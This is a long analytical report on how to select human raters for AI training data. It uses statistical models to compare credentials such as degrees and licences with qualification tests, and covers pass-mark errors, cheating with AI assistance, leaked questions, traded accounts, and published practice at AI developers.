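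### How close are these cases to rating AI answers?

The forecasting studies resemble rating in an important way, because people make many separate judgements that researchers can each check against a reliable answer. But forecasting how online workers respond to a bonus takes little specialist knowledge. Almost everyone has some idea of what motivates people, whereas few can tell whether a derivation in quantum mechanics is correct. On GPQA's science questions, skilled outsiders with web access still did much worse than PhD holders. The success of the best students in the keyboard experiment therefore doesn't show that well-chosen undergraduates could replace physicists as raters.

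The nuclear panels are closer in this respect, because the experts answered technical questions from their own fields. However, they estimated unknown quantities, while raters usually judge someone else's answer. Hiring research is even further from rating, because job performance includes much more than accuracy. The exam for Chinese ophthalmologists is the closest to rating, but the published results don't show whether exam scores or credentials predicted accuracy better.

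| Study | People | Credential | Test | Measure of accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Pope | 208 academics | Rank, citations, field | One trial forecast | Error on 14 other forecasts | Trial forecast weakly predictive; credentials no help |
| DellaVigna and Pope | 465 students and 762 online workers, compared with the academics | Being an academic | Trial forecast, plus confidence and time spent | Error on 14 other forecasts | Academics better than either group as a whole; best fifth of students better than academics; best fifth of online workers about equal to them |
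| DellaVigna and Vivalt | More than 4,700 forecasters | Being an academic, expertise in the field | Accuracy on other studies | Accuracy on 66 projects | Academics slightly better; field no help; accuracy carried over between studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | Seven panels of 4 to 8 experts | Citations by other panel members | Seed questions | Calibration × information on the same seed questions | Test-based weights best in all seven, but with an unfair advantage |
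| Sackett and colleagues | Workers in many occupations | Years of experience | Job-knowledge tests, work samples | Overall job performance | Correlations of 0.40 and 0.33 for tests, 0.07 for experience |

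## How long must a test be, and when does a credential beat it?

If applicants differ widely in accuracy, a test of about 20 items helps a great deal, and each further item adds less than the one before. A credential beats such a test only if its holders are far more accurate than everyone else and there are about as many of them as places to fill. Both results come from a simple model of test scores, which a recruiter can fit to her own applicants.

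### From a score to an expected accuracy

In the model, applicants' true accuracies follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The average accuracy is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and for a given average, a larger *a* + *b* means that applicants' accuracies are closer together. With *a* = 14 and *b* = 6, the average is 70% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, as in the recruiter's pool of 100 applicants.

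A candidate then gets *k* of *n* items right. If she has the same chance on every item, the best estimate of her true accuracy is

expected accuracy = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

as Keats and Lord (1962), in *A Theoretical Distribution for Mental Test Scores*, showed. It is as if every candidate had already taken a test of *a* + *b* items and got *a* of them right. Without a test, the best prediction for anyone is the group average, as Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, points out. After a 20-item test, the recruiter should expect an accuracy of 70% from someone who got 14 right and 55% from someone who got 8 right. A perfect score predicts only 34/40, or 85%, because the highest scorers were usually lucky as well as good.

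The estimate for any one person remains rough. Keats and Lord worked out ranges for a 20-item test that 100 children took. A child who got 14 right probably had a true accuracy between 55% and 90%, and a child who got 10 right probably had one between 30% and 70%.

The recruiter can estimate *a* and *b* from her applicants' scores. She first calculates

reliability = n/(n − 1) × (1 − m(n − m) / (n·v))

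where *m* is the average number of right answers and *v* is the variance of the scores. For the 20-item test described at the start, with an average of 14 and a variance of 8, this again gives 0.5. In the model, reliability also equals

n / (n + a + b)

so *a* + *b* is 20, and the average of 70% makes *a* 14. With only 100 applicants, the variance is uncertain by about 14%, and an error of that size would move the reliability to 0.41 or 0.57.

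Real test-takers sometimes look much like this pool. Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden fitted the model to the scores of 184 psychology students on a 19-item statistics test (*Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items*). Their estimates imply an average accuracy of 81%, a standard deviation of 9 points and a reliability of 0.52. People differed more in the six sets of scores that Keats and Lord used, which came mostly from national testing programmes. Keats and Lord's figures imply an *a* + *b* between about 4 and 14, so a 20-item test would have had a reliability between 0.59 and 0.82.

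### What a longer test adds

If the recruiter hires the highest scorers, their average accuracy exceeds the pool's by about

gain = selection intensity × √reliability × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of true accuracy. The square root of reliability is the correlation between scores and true accuracy. Selection intensity is how far above the mean the people hired score on average, which is 1.4 standard deviations for the top fifth, as in the forecasting study. It equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off (0.28) divided by the share of applicants hired (0.2). Recruiters look up both quantities in *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*.

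The formula assumes accuracy follows a bell curve, which slightly exaggerates how good the best people are, since nobody's accuracy can exceed 100%. The last column therefore gives the gain calculated directly from the Beta distribution.

| Items | Reliability | Gain by the formula | Gain from the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 8.1 points | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 0.50 | 9.9 points | 9.3 points |
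| 40 | 0.67 | 11.4 points | 10.7 points |
| 100 | 0.83 | 12.8 points | 12.0 points |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 14.0 points | 13.2 points |

A 20-item test provides about 70% of the gain from a perfect test. Adding another 20 items raises the average accuracy of the people hired by about 1.5 points, and the next 60 together add slightly less than that.

How long the test must be depends on how much the applicants differ. The reliability reaches 0.5 when the number of items equals *a* + *b*, and

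a + b = average × (1 − average) / spread² − 1

with the average and the spread written as proportions. Suppose all the applicants are specialists with an average accuracy of 85% and a spread of 5 points. Then *a* + *b* is 50, so the recruiter would need 50 items for the reliability that 20 gave her before. A 20-item test would raise accuracy by only about 4 points, and even a perfect test by only 7.

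In an open crowd, a very short test can be enough. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, simulated 31 workers answering yes-or-no questions, with an average accuracy of 53% and a spread of 22 points. Many did little better than chance, and some did worse. In such a pool, a ten-item test would have a reliability of 0.70. Li and Liu varied the length of the qualifying test from 3 to 45 items and found that longer tests made good workers easier to identify, which made the final labels more accurate.

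A longer job also justifies a longer test. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, which would mean 20 questions for someone who labels 400 items and 50 for someone who labels 2,500. But the rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price, where researchers used the control questions to measure each worker's quality, so it may not suit a test that decides who gets hired.

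### How large the credential's advantage must be

Suppose a share *p* of the applicants hold a credential, and holders are more accurate than the others by a certain gap. If the recruiter hires only holders, choosing among them at random, their average accuracy exceeds the pool's by

gain = (1 − p) × gap

This works only if there are enough holders to fill every place. If a fifth of the applicants hold the credential and she hires that many, the gain is 0.8 times the gap. The credential would then match a 20-item test if the gap were about 12 points, and beat a test of any length if the gap were more than about 17 points.

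If there are too few holders, she has to fill the remaining places with other applicants. With *h* as the share of applicants hired, the gain becomes

gain = p × (1/h − 1) × gap

The table assumes that she hires a fifth of the applicants and that the whole pool has a spread of 10 points.

| Applicants who hold the credential | Gain as a share of the gap | Gap needed to match a 20-item test |
|---|---|---|
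| 5% | 0.2 | 50 points |
| 10% | 0.4 | 25 points |
| 20% | 0.8 | 12 points |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20 points |

A gap of 50 points between holders and non-holders is impossible when the applicant pool has a spread of 10. If half the applicants hold the credential, a gap of 20 points is barely possible, because nearly everyone within each group would need the same accuracy. The recruiter also can't fill most places with holders if the credential is rare, or use it to choose among the many holders if it is common.

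The medical licence described at the start, which half the applicants held, is too common in this sense. It correlated with accuracy as strongly as a 20-item test would in such a pool (0.71). But hiring 20 of the 50 holders at random gains only 7 points, half of their 14-point lead, which is less than a ten-item test would gain. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) showed that a correlation directly measures the benefit of selection if the predictor and the outcome have similarly shaped distributions. A licence that people either have or lack does not meet this condition, so comparing its correlation with a test score's would mislead recruiters.

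The recruiter can also use both. If a fifth of the applicants hold a credential that is as useful as a 20-item test, ranking everyone by the credential and the test together gains about 11.5 points, which is about what a 40-item test would gain alone.

### When specialists and outsiders apply together

Suppose a fifth of the applicants are PhD holders and the rest are outsiders, and the two groups average 65% and 34%, as on GPQA's science questions. Assume also that each group has a standard deviation of 10 points. That is probably too wide for the outsiders, because nearly one in five of them would then do worse than guessing on questions with four options.

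The table shows the average accuracy of the people hired. The figures for the 50-item test use a bell-curve approximation.

| Recruiter's method | Hiring a fifth of applicants | Hiring a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| PhD alone | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 20-item test alone | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| 50-item test alone | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| PhD and 20-item test | 65.2% | 70.5% |
| PhD and 50-item test | 65.4% | 71.7% |

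When the recruiter needs to hire a fifth of the candidates, requiring a PhD works better than using the 20-item test. Few outsiders get a high score by luck, but outsiders outnumber PhD holders four to one, so they make up 28% of the people the test selects. These outsiders average only 48% accuracy. The test needs about 60 items to match the PhD requirement, and even a perfect test would reach an average accuracy of only 66%. Adding a 20-item test to the PhD requirement barely helps, because the recruiter has to hire nearly all the PhD holders anyway.

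If she needs only a tenth, selecting by the 20-item test alone beats selecting by PhD alone by about 4 points. She does even better if she tests the PhD holders and takes the higher-scoring half, who average 70.5%. Testing is therefore more useful when the supply of specialists is large enough.

To combine the two predictors for one candidate, she should use the Beta distribution of the candidate's own group. For PhD holders, *a* is 14.1 and *b* is 7.6. For outsiders, *a* is 7.3 and *b* is 14.2. If a candidate from each group gets 14 of 20 right, the expected accuracies are

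PhD holder: (14.1 + 14) / (21.7 + 20) ≈ 67%

outsider: (7.3 + 14) / (21.5 + 20) ≈ 51%

The recruiter should expect less of the outsider because high scores are more often due to luck in a group whose average is low. The PhD is worth about seven right answers here, since a PhD holder with 8 right and an outsider with 15 right both have an expected accuracy of about 53–54%. Ranking everyone by expected accuracy gives the highest average accuracy among the people hired. Recruiters choose this way in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), which models hiring from two groups.

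The method puts good outsiders at a disadvantage. An outsider with a true accuracy of 70% will typically get 14 of 20 items right, and the recruiter will underestimate her accuracy by 19 percentage points. She would need a perfect score to rank above an untested PhD holder. A longer test reduces this disadvantage. She would need 40 right answers on a 50-item test, or 72 on a 100-item test. The recruiter could therefore offer a second test to outsiders who do well on the first.

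Another reason to test some people for longer is that luck may affect their scores more. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) shows that a recruiter can measure two groups equally well by giving proportionally more tests to the group whose scores depend more on luck. For example, people who take the test in a second language may sometimes miss an item because they misread it. If this doubles the variance due to luck, they need 40 items where others need 20.

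### What a pass mark gets wrong

Many recruiters set a pass mark instead of ranking candidates. If the mark is 16 out of 20, someone whose true accuracy is 70% passes about 24% of the time, and someone whose true accuracy is 85% fails about 17% of the time. De Gruijter (1985), in *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM*, gives the same 17% and calculates that someone who is 65% accurate would pass 12% of the time.

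Raising the pass mark excludes more weak raters but also more good ones, and only a longer test can reduce both errors. An approximation that de Gruijter discusses gives the necessary length as

n = (z × (s₁ + s₂) / (π₂ − π₁))²

where π₁ is the accuracy of a rater who should fail, π₂ is the accuracy of one who should pass, and *s* is √(π(1 − π)) for each. The value of *z* depends on the acceptable error rate and is 1.645 for 5%. Separating 70% raters from 85% raters with 5% errors in each direction takes about 80 items. De Gruijter notes that the original method tends to give slightly too short a test.

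A slightly longer test can make one of the errors more common, because the pass mark must be a whole number. In de Gruijter's figures, the best pass mark is 10 for both a 12-item and a 13-item test, so the extra item raises the chance that a rater who answers 65% of items correctly will pass from 15% to 28%.

The mix of applicants matters too. In the recruiter's original pool, which averages 70%, about 32% of applicants would pass by getting at least 16 of 20 right. But only about four in ten of those who pass have a true accuracy of 80% or more. The rest were lucky, and there are many of them because most applicants are somewhat below 80%. She would have to raise the pass mark to 18 for most of those who passed to be that accurate. So even if all raters scored at least 80% on the qualification test, they won't necessarily get 80% of their work right.

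Mellenbergh and colleagues estimated errors of a similar size in real exams. They counted students as competent if they could answer at least 80% of all the questions that might have been set. On the 19-item statistics test, with a pass mark of 15, about 16% of students passed without being competent and 7% failed despite being competent. On five other tests from the same course, between 7% and 26% of students got the wrong result. The lowest of these error rates isn't reassuring, because 98% of the students who took that test were below the standard, so failing everyone would have been wrong for only 2%.

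Recruiters also lose information if they use a pass mark and ignore how far above it applicants scored. Choosing at random among applicants with at least 16 right answers would gain 7.7 points, compared with 9.3 for hiring the highest scorers. Ranking applicants on a test half as long would gain about as much as using the pass mark.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model treats each item as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if several items share a text or an image. Suppose a test has four passages with five questions each, and that a person's errors on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The number of independent items that would be equally informative is

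n / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3)

or about nine for a 20-item test. The gain in the original pool falls from 9.9 points to 7.8. Replacing the four passages with 20 short texts that have one question each would restore it.

The model also assumes that all items are equally difficult. Van der Linden's *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty* shows that this is a strict requirement when everyone takes the same test, but leaves open how much it matters in practice. It seems to matter little for pass marks. A rater with 70% accuracy reaches 16 out of 20 about 24% of the time if all items are equally difficult, and about 21% of the time if she has a 90% chance of getting each item right on half the test and a 50% chance on the other half. Items that everyone gets right do more harm, because a 20-item test with ten of them has only ten items that can separate the candidates.

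The Beta distribution did not fit two of the seven further tests that Mellenbergh and colleagues considered, one of which had scores with more than one peak. A pool of specialists and outsiders can produce such scores, so the two groups need separate distributions. Wilcox warns in *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test* that a poor fit can seriously distort the estimated reliability and that the calculation can also give impossible values for *a* and *b*. For example, if applicants average 14 out of 20 with a variance of only 4, the estimated reliability is slightly below zero, and the recruiter has no evidence that her test separates good raters from bad ones.

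Estimating reliability from one sitting also makes a test look more reliable than it is. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that such estimates usually overlook differences between occasions. An applicant who slept badly may do worse on every item, and the formula treats this as lower ability. Having some applicants take a second version on another day would show how much their scores change.

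The most damaging flaw a test can have is items that don't resemble the work. The gain is then multiplied by the correlation between people's true accuracy on the two kinds of item. If that correlation is 0.5, a 20-item test gains 5 points instead of 10, and even a perfectly reliable test gains only 7. A credential held by a fifth of the applicants would beat such a test at any length if its holders were at least 9 points more accurate on the work. Lengthening the test to 100 items would raise its gain only to about 6 points, while 20 items taken from the work itself would gain about 10.

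## When does a credential or a test score stop meaning what it seems to?

A test score is misleading if the applicant had help from an AI model, had seen the questions before or becomes careless once hired. A credential is misleading if it is forged, if its holder lets someone else do the work, or if it is in the wrong subject. Supervised tests prevent much cheating, and hidden check items can catch careless raters and borrowed accounts because they test whoever is doing the work.

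### Applicants who ask an AI model

An unsupervised knowledge test may measure only whether an applicant has access to a good model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, compared with about 70% for PhD holders. An applicant with no scientific training could therefore outscore a physicist by copying the questions into a chatbot.

Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI to complete their work vary by platform and task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% used a language model when summarising a text. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in summer 2025 and found signs of AI use in 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and in 84% on Amazon Mechanical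 Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so this common credential did not keep AI users out. But each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions to research studies. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it to help with at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. Just 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, since three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. Assistance was more common on studies that paid more, so more people may be tempted to use AI on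 a test that leads to well-paid work.

Paid experts use AI too, though the evidence does not show how often. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) hired 60 people to describe software they would like to have, and replaced eight submissions because of low quality or banned AI use. Five came from specialists in user experience and three from laypeople. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who help improve OpenAI's models. One said that people lose the work for using AI "all the time", and another shared what appeared to be their own termination letter.

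Even a few applicants who use AI can make a test much less useful, because the test selects them. Suppose ten of the recruiter's 100 applicants answer her 20 questions with a model that is right 96% of the time. Without it, they would average 70%, like everyone else. With it, they will get about 19 right, so nearly all of them will be among the 20 she hires. The test then raises average accuracy by 5.6 points instead of 9.3. If 20 applicants use the model, the gain is about 2 points.

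A small rise in the average score can hide the problem. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2020 review of 49 studies in which unsupervised people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on ability tests than supervised ones. The advantage was largest where answers were easy to look up. The ten model users in the example would raise the average of all 100 applicants by a similar amount, 0.18 standard deviations or only half a question, but would take about half the places.

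More recent data show that supervised and unsupervised results can diverge widely. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics placement test used by more than 400 American colleges. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating an on-screen graph. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% on unsupervised tests but fell by 25% on supervised ones. A 60% chance of answering correctly would rise to 74% with the first change and fall to 53% with the second.

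### Detecting and preventing AI use

Asking applicants whether they used AI doesn't help much. In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, about 63% of Prolific workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users resembled the 408 people whose histories the researchers saw, at least 43% of all workers would have used it on a study. When asked directly, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study.

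Timing doesn't reliably identify individuals either. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students became about 12% faster on word problems relative to graph problems. But in the drone survey, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of ten minutes against six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Copying a sum into a chatbot saves time, but collecting and pasting several written answers may not.

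Records of copying and pasting are better evidence that an applicant used a model than records of tab switching, because people switch browser tabs for many reasons. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied the survey's text and pasted text from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once per written question. But an applicant can photograph a multiple-choice question with her phone and click on the model's answer without copying anything.

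Software that detects AI-written text cannot help with multiple-choice tests. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not cover. Detectors can also be erratic on written text. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), researchers drew ten random batches of 40 comments from the same pool. A detector classified nine as human and scored the tenth as 80.5% AI. According to an internal guide that Cox obtained, people who review OpenAI's contractors should not use such tools, because the tools are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead.

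Bans and technical barriers reduce AI use without ending it. Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved it by asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Another 14% left no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the code that recorded it.

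There is less evidence on screen recording. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* offered a $5 bonus for a recording, and only 11 people sent one. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) grouped 52 students by how often they selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page, but did not establish whether the students whose behavior looked suspicious had cheated. A recording also doesn't show what an applicant is doing on a second device.

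In-person supervision has the best support. The students who became faster on unsupervised word problems did not become faster on supervised ones. A recruiter who can't afford to supervise 100 people could test everyone at home, then give only the best 40 a second, supervised test. She should then hire on the supervised scores rather than use them only to catch cheats. An honest applicant who gets 19 of 20 right at home has about a one in six chance of getting 14 or fewer on the second test, because part of her first score was luck. The average AI user would also get 14 without help, so a sharp drop doesn't prove that someone cheated.

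### Leaked questions

Applicants may have seen the questions before. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, some participants found questions from two published tests posted in full online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data early for one of the tests. A recruiter would be unwise to trust applicants in the same way when a job depends on the result. Some applicants also look for coaching. *Humans in the machine*, published by bianet, quotes a Reddit post asking how to pass the interview at Mercor, a company that supplies raters to AI developers.

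A small leak of test answers has a large effect on applicants near the pass mark. If an applicant with a true accuracy of 70% already knows the answers to five of 20 questions, her chance of getting at least 16 right rises from 24% to 52%. If she knows ten, her chance rises to 85%.

Recruiters can draw each applicant's questions at random from a larger bank. With a bank of 200, an applicant who has memorised a friend's 20 questions will see about two of them on her own test. If four friends share their questions with her, she will see about seven. Recruiters therefore have to expand the bank as the number of applicants grows, or keep replacing questions.

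Replacing questions is expensive if specialists have to write them. In the trial for *QuALITY*'s question writers, ten questions took about two hours. At that pace, 200 medical questions would take 40 hours. Mint reports that a dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour through Mercor, and at that rate the questions would cost $10,000 before anyone checks the answers. A project can replace its questions more cheaply if it regularly receives cases that are later confirmed, such as scans followed by biopsies. Including a few new questions in every version also helps reveal a leak, because after a leak later applicants will do better on the old questions but not on the new ones.

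### Accuracy after admission

Most raters seem to stay about as accurate as they were when they started. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers who had completed more than 100 tasks and found that their accuracy changed very little between their first task and their last. It counted a worker as right when she agreed with the majority, and the majority matched the researchers' own judgement in 98% of a sample of 1,000 cases. But people who complete that many tasks may be more consistent than most raters.

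Hidden check items also revealed few problems in *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), where workers marked disease names in medical texts. Of the 346 people who took the qualification test, 145 passed and did some of the work. The project later blocked only one of them for repeatedly failing the check items.

Some people do get worse, however, and simple attention checks can miss it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analysed 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in one sitting. The accuracy of 18 of them (fewer than 1%) fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second, though some of those falls may be due to chance. Two of the three workers the researchers chose as examples of changing accuracy had passed the attention checks.

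Raters also speed up, which may be due to practice or carelessness. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studied workers who judged whether statements were true. Their average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first batch to 140 in the fourth, and their judgements were worse in later batches.

A rater can also stop trying. One contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Such a person could easily pass a qualification test first.

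Hidden check items reveal sabotage much faster than a mild decline in accuracy. Suppose one item in 20 is a check item. As with a qualification test, it takes about 80 check items to tell 85% accuracy from 70% with reasonable confidence, so a rater whose accuracy fell that much would label about 1,600 items before the check items revealed it. If she sabotaged the work by choosing at random between two answers, about 17 check items would be enough, which she would reach after about 340 labels.

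Developers can reduce the harm from detecting an inaccurate rater late by checking work before accepting it. When *QuALITY* removed someone for low accuracy, it discarded all of that person's answers from the round and paid others to redo the work. Redoing work delays the data.

If a rater starts using an AI model that knows the answers to the check items, those items won't reveal it, and she may even look more accurate. Some check items should therefore be cases that current models get wrong, and the developer will have to replace these as models improve.

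A test score can also go out of date when the work changes. bianet describes a communications specialist whose client, soon after she started, sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A rater who was accurate with 30 minutes per task may not be accurate with 10. New guidelines can have the same effect, so recruiters should retest raters on a few items whenever the rules or time limits change.

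### Tests of the wrong skill

A chemist who passes a chemistry exam may still skim an AI's answer, miss a wrong unit or ignore half the rubric. Carelessness like this may explain why one physician did worse than a medical student at labelling X-ray reports.

Even a test that samples the work may fail to measure endurance. In Zhang and colleagues' first test, eight people earned the higher of two passing grades and 18 earned the lower. Four of the eight went on to finish the hour-long second test, as did eight of the 18, so the grade did little to predict who would keep going. The researchers also found that they could not distinguish a worker's ratings from random noise unless she completed at least eight of the ten longer tasks.

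Test questions may also be more clear-cut than the work. *QuALITY* set a lower accuracy threshold for keeping the job than for getting it, because the later questions tended to be more subjective. A recruiter who tests raters only on questions with obvious answers will overestimate their accuracy on the job.

To test the right skills, the recruiter could show applicants real AI answers with known errors and ask them to apply the project's rubric. If ten answers contain factual errors and ten break a rule in the rubric, she can score the two sets separately to see whether an applicant lacks knowledge or care. But each score would depend on only ten items, so she would need a longer test to rank applicants on both.

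### False, borrowed and mismatched credentials

The person doing the work may not be the person the recruiter approved. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in online groups that trade accounts for AI training work. Many of the accounts were for Outlier, a platform owned by the data supplier Scale AI. One man with a Kenyan phone number wanted to register an account using a reporter's Spanish phone number and identity document. Another said he had worked through a Canadian account and received half the earnings. A third said he managed a team that worked on mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

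Some of these claims may be false, since scammers use the same groups. The reporters paid one seller $100 and never received an account. But the trade appears widespread. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling real or fake accounts, about 40 of which have been removed. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

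If someone passes a qualification test and then hands the account to another person, neither the test score nor the owner's degree is evidence of how accurate the new user will be. Hidden check items still measure the accuracy of whoever is doing the work, but they don't verify identity, and someone with a false identity may be good at the job. PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026) describes North Korean operatives who used forged résumés and identity documents to get remote jobs, mostly outside data labelling. When a security adviser exposed one of them, the employer was reluctant to believe it because the operative was one of its best workers. A developer might still want to exclude such a person to protect confidential data.

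Recruiters can check a licence against the issuing body's register and repeat identity checks at random during the work. These checks have drawbacks for raters as well as recruiters. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports that workers sued Mercor for allegedly collecting and exposing their personal data.

A rater's degree may be genuine but in the wrong subject for the work. *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) describes a group of raters who needed a master's degree or a PhD and typically came from writing, teaching or creative fields. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report that Google's raters work on subjects as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Neither account says who judged which subject, but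 a requirement for any advanced degree would allow a writer with one to judge astrophysics. The GPQA results suggest that even highly skilled people can do badly outside their own field. Recruiters should therefore ask what applicants studied and have worked on recently, and test them on questions from that area.

The same degree may also mean less over time. Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to the time they spent on graph problems. Students who earn credit mainly through unsupervised coursework may therefore know less than earlier graduates with the same degree. The study covers introductory mathematics, so the same decline is only a possibility in medicine or law, where supervised exams are common.

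### What a credential offers that a score does not

A degree or licence usually covers more of a subject than a short test can. Suppose a medical project involves 50 topics and an applicant doesn't know one of them, such as drug interactions. A test with one question on each of 20 randomly chosen topics has a 60% chance of leaving that topic out. Years of training and several long exams are more likely to have revealed the gap, although someone can pass an exam without knowing every topic in it.

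A doctor who could lose her licence also has a stronger reason than most crowd workers to be honest about her identity and qualifications. Crowd workers often face no penalty for breaking the rules. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 in which workers had used ChatGPT despite explicit instructions not to, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all 60. It is less clear that the risk of losing her licence makes a doctor label more carefully, because medical regulators mainly deal with the treatment of patients and may never hear about a careless rating.

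Regulators and customers may also care who supplied the labels. The Chinese project on retinal photographs, for example, required board certification as well as an exam. A hospital buying software checked against those photographs knows what a certified ophthalmologist is, but would learn little from a score of 84% on an unfamiliar test. If a customer accepts labels only from licensed doctors, a developer cannot use a medical student's labels for that project, even if they are more accurate.

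## How do AI developers select raters now, and what would the evidence change?

Large AI developers have published little since 2022 about how they choose raters. Two expert projects from 2026 required a credential and then tested the people who held it, which fits the evidence better than relying on either alone. Developers could improve on this by requiring credentials only where people without them do badly, and by publishing how accurate their chosen raters are.

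### What large developers have published

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents on six series of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. One of its ten questions was how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The documents mostly explain what raters did but give few details of how the companies selected and trained them.

OpenAI's fullest account of how it selects raters covers InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained using human rankings of its answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It screened candidates mainly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. About 90% of the contractors had an undergraduate or master's degree, but Chalkidis doesn't list a degree among the requirements.

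This was a work sample, but the answer key was the researchers' own opinion. That makes sense for teaching a model what its developers prefer, which OpenAI acknowledged was the aim, but it is a weaker test of whether raters notice false statements. OpenAI also had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone who agrees with the researchers about which answer is more helpful may still miss a factual error, so the final evaluation needed its own test items.

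Anthropic used a platform credential instead of a test for a similar project in 2022. It mainly hired American workers with Amazon's "Masters" badge and kept those who produced the most work. It did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. It let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant because it hoped to collect varied opinions, and a strict agreement test would have worked against that goal. But the badge had mixed results on photographs of cattle and retinas, and the amount of work someone produces doesn't measure accuracy. Even a short test would probably have helped Anthropic choose better raters for questions of fact.

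Later documents contain less detail about how raters are selected. Chalkidis found no further information from OpenAI about selecting raters for GPT-4 or its successors, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic wrote that outside platforms engage and manage its workers for Claude 3. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for some of its data, but described no screening or training. Journalists have reported, however, that one group of Google's raters needed a master's degree or a PhD. The companies may still test raters without publishing the details, or may leave the testing to suppliers.

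### Projects that use both credentials and tests

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has described its recruitment of experts in more detail. *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,346 professional tasks for testing AI models in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Every expert had at least three years of practical experience. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences, and about 61% were affiliated with leading Chinese universities.

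These credentials were not enough for admission. Candidates took an exam in their own field, then did a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior colleague reviewed each trial and either rejected unsatisfactory work or sent it back for revision. A trial that candidates can revise is useful as training, but it distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones less well than a single attempt, so the reviewer should keep a record of the first attempt.

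Evidence from mammography gives some support to the three-year minimum, since the least experienced readers were also the least accurate. It is less clear that requiring a leading university helps, because the studies of academics and life scientists covered rank, citations and reputation, not universities.

The account of recruitment in *XpertBench* doesn't give how many candidates failed the exam or how accurate those who passed were. The experts' accuracy also matters for the project's AI judge. Experts mark an answer from GPT-5 against a detailed rubric and explain their marks, and another model follows their example when it scores new answers. The project measures the judge's reliability by how often it agrees with experts minus how often it disagrees, and reports 52%. If every case counted as one or the other, the judge agreed with experts 76% of the time. If the judge copied an error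 that the experts share, this measure would count it as agreement.

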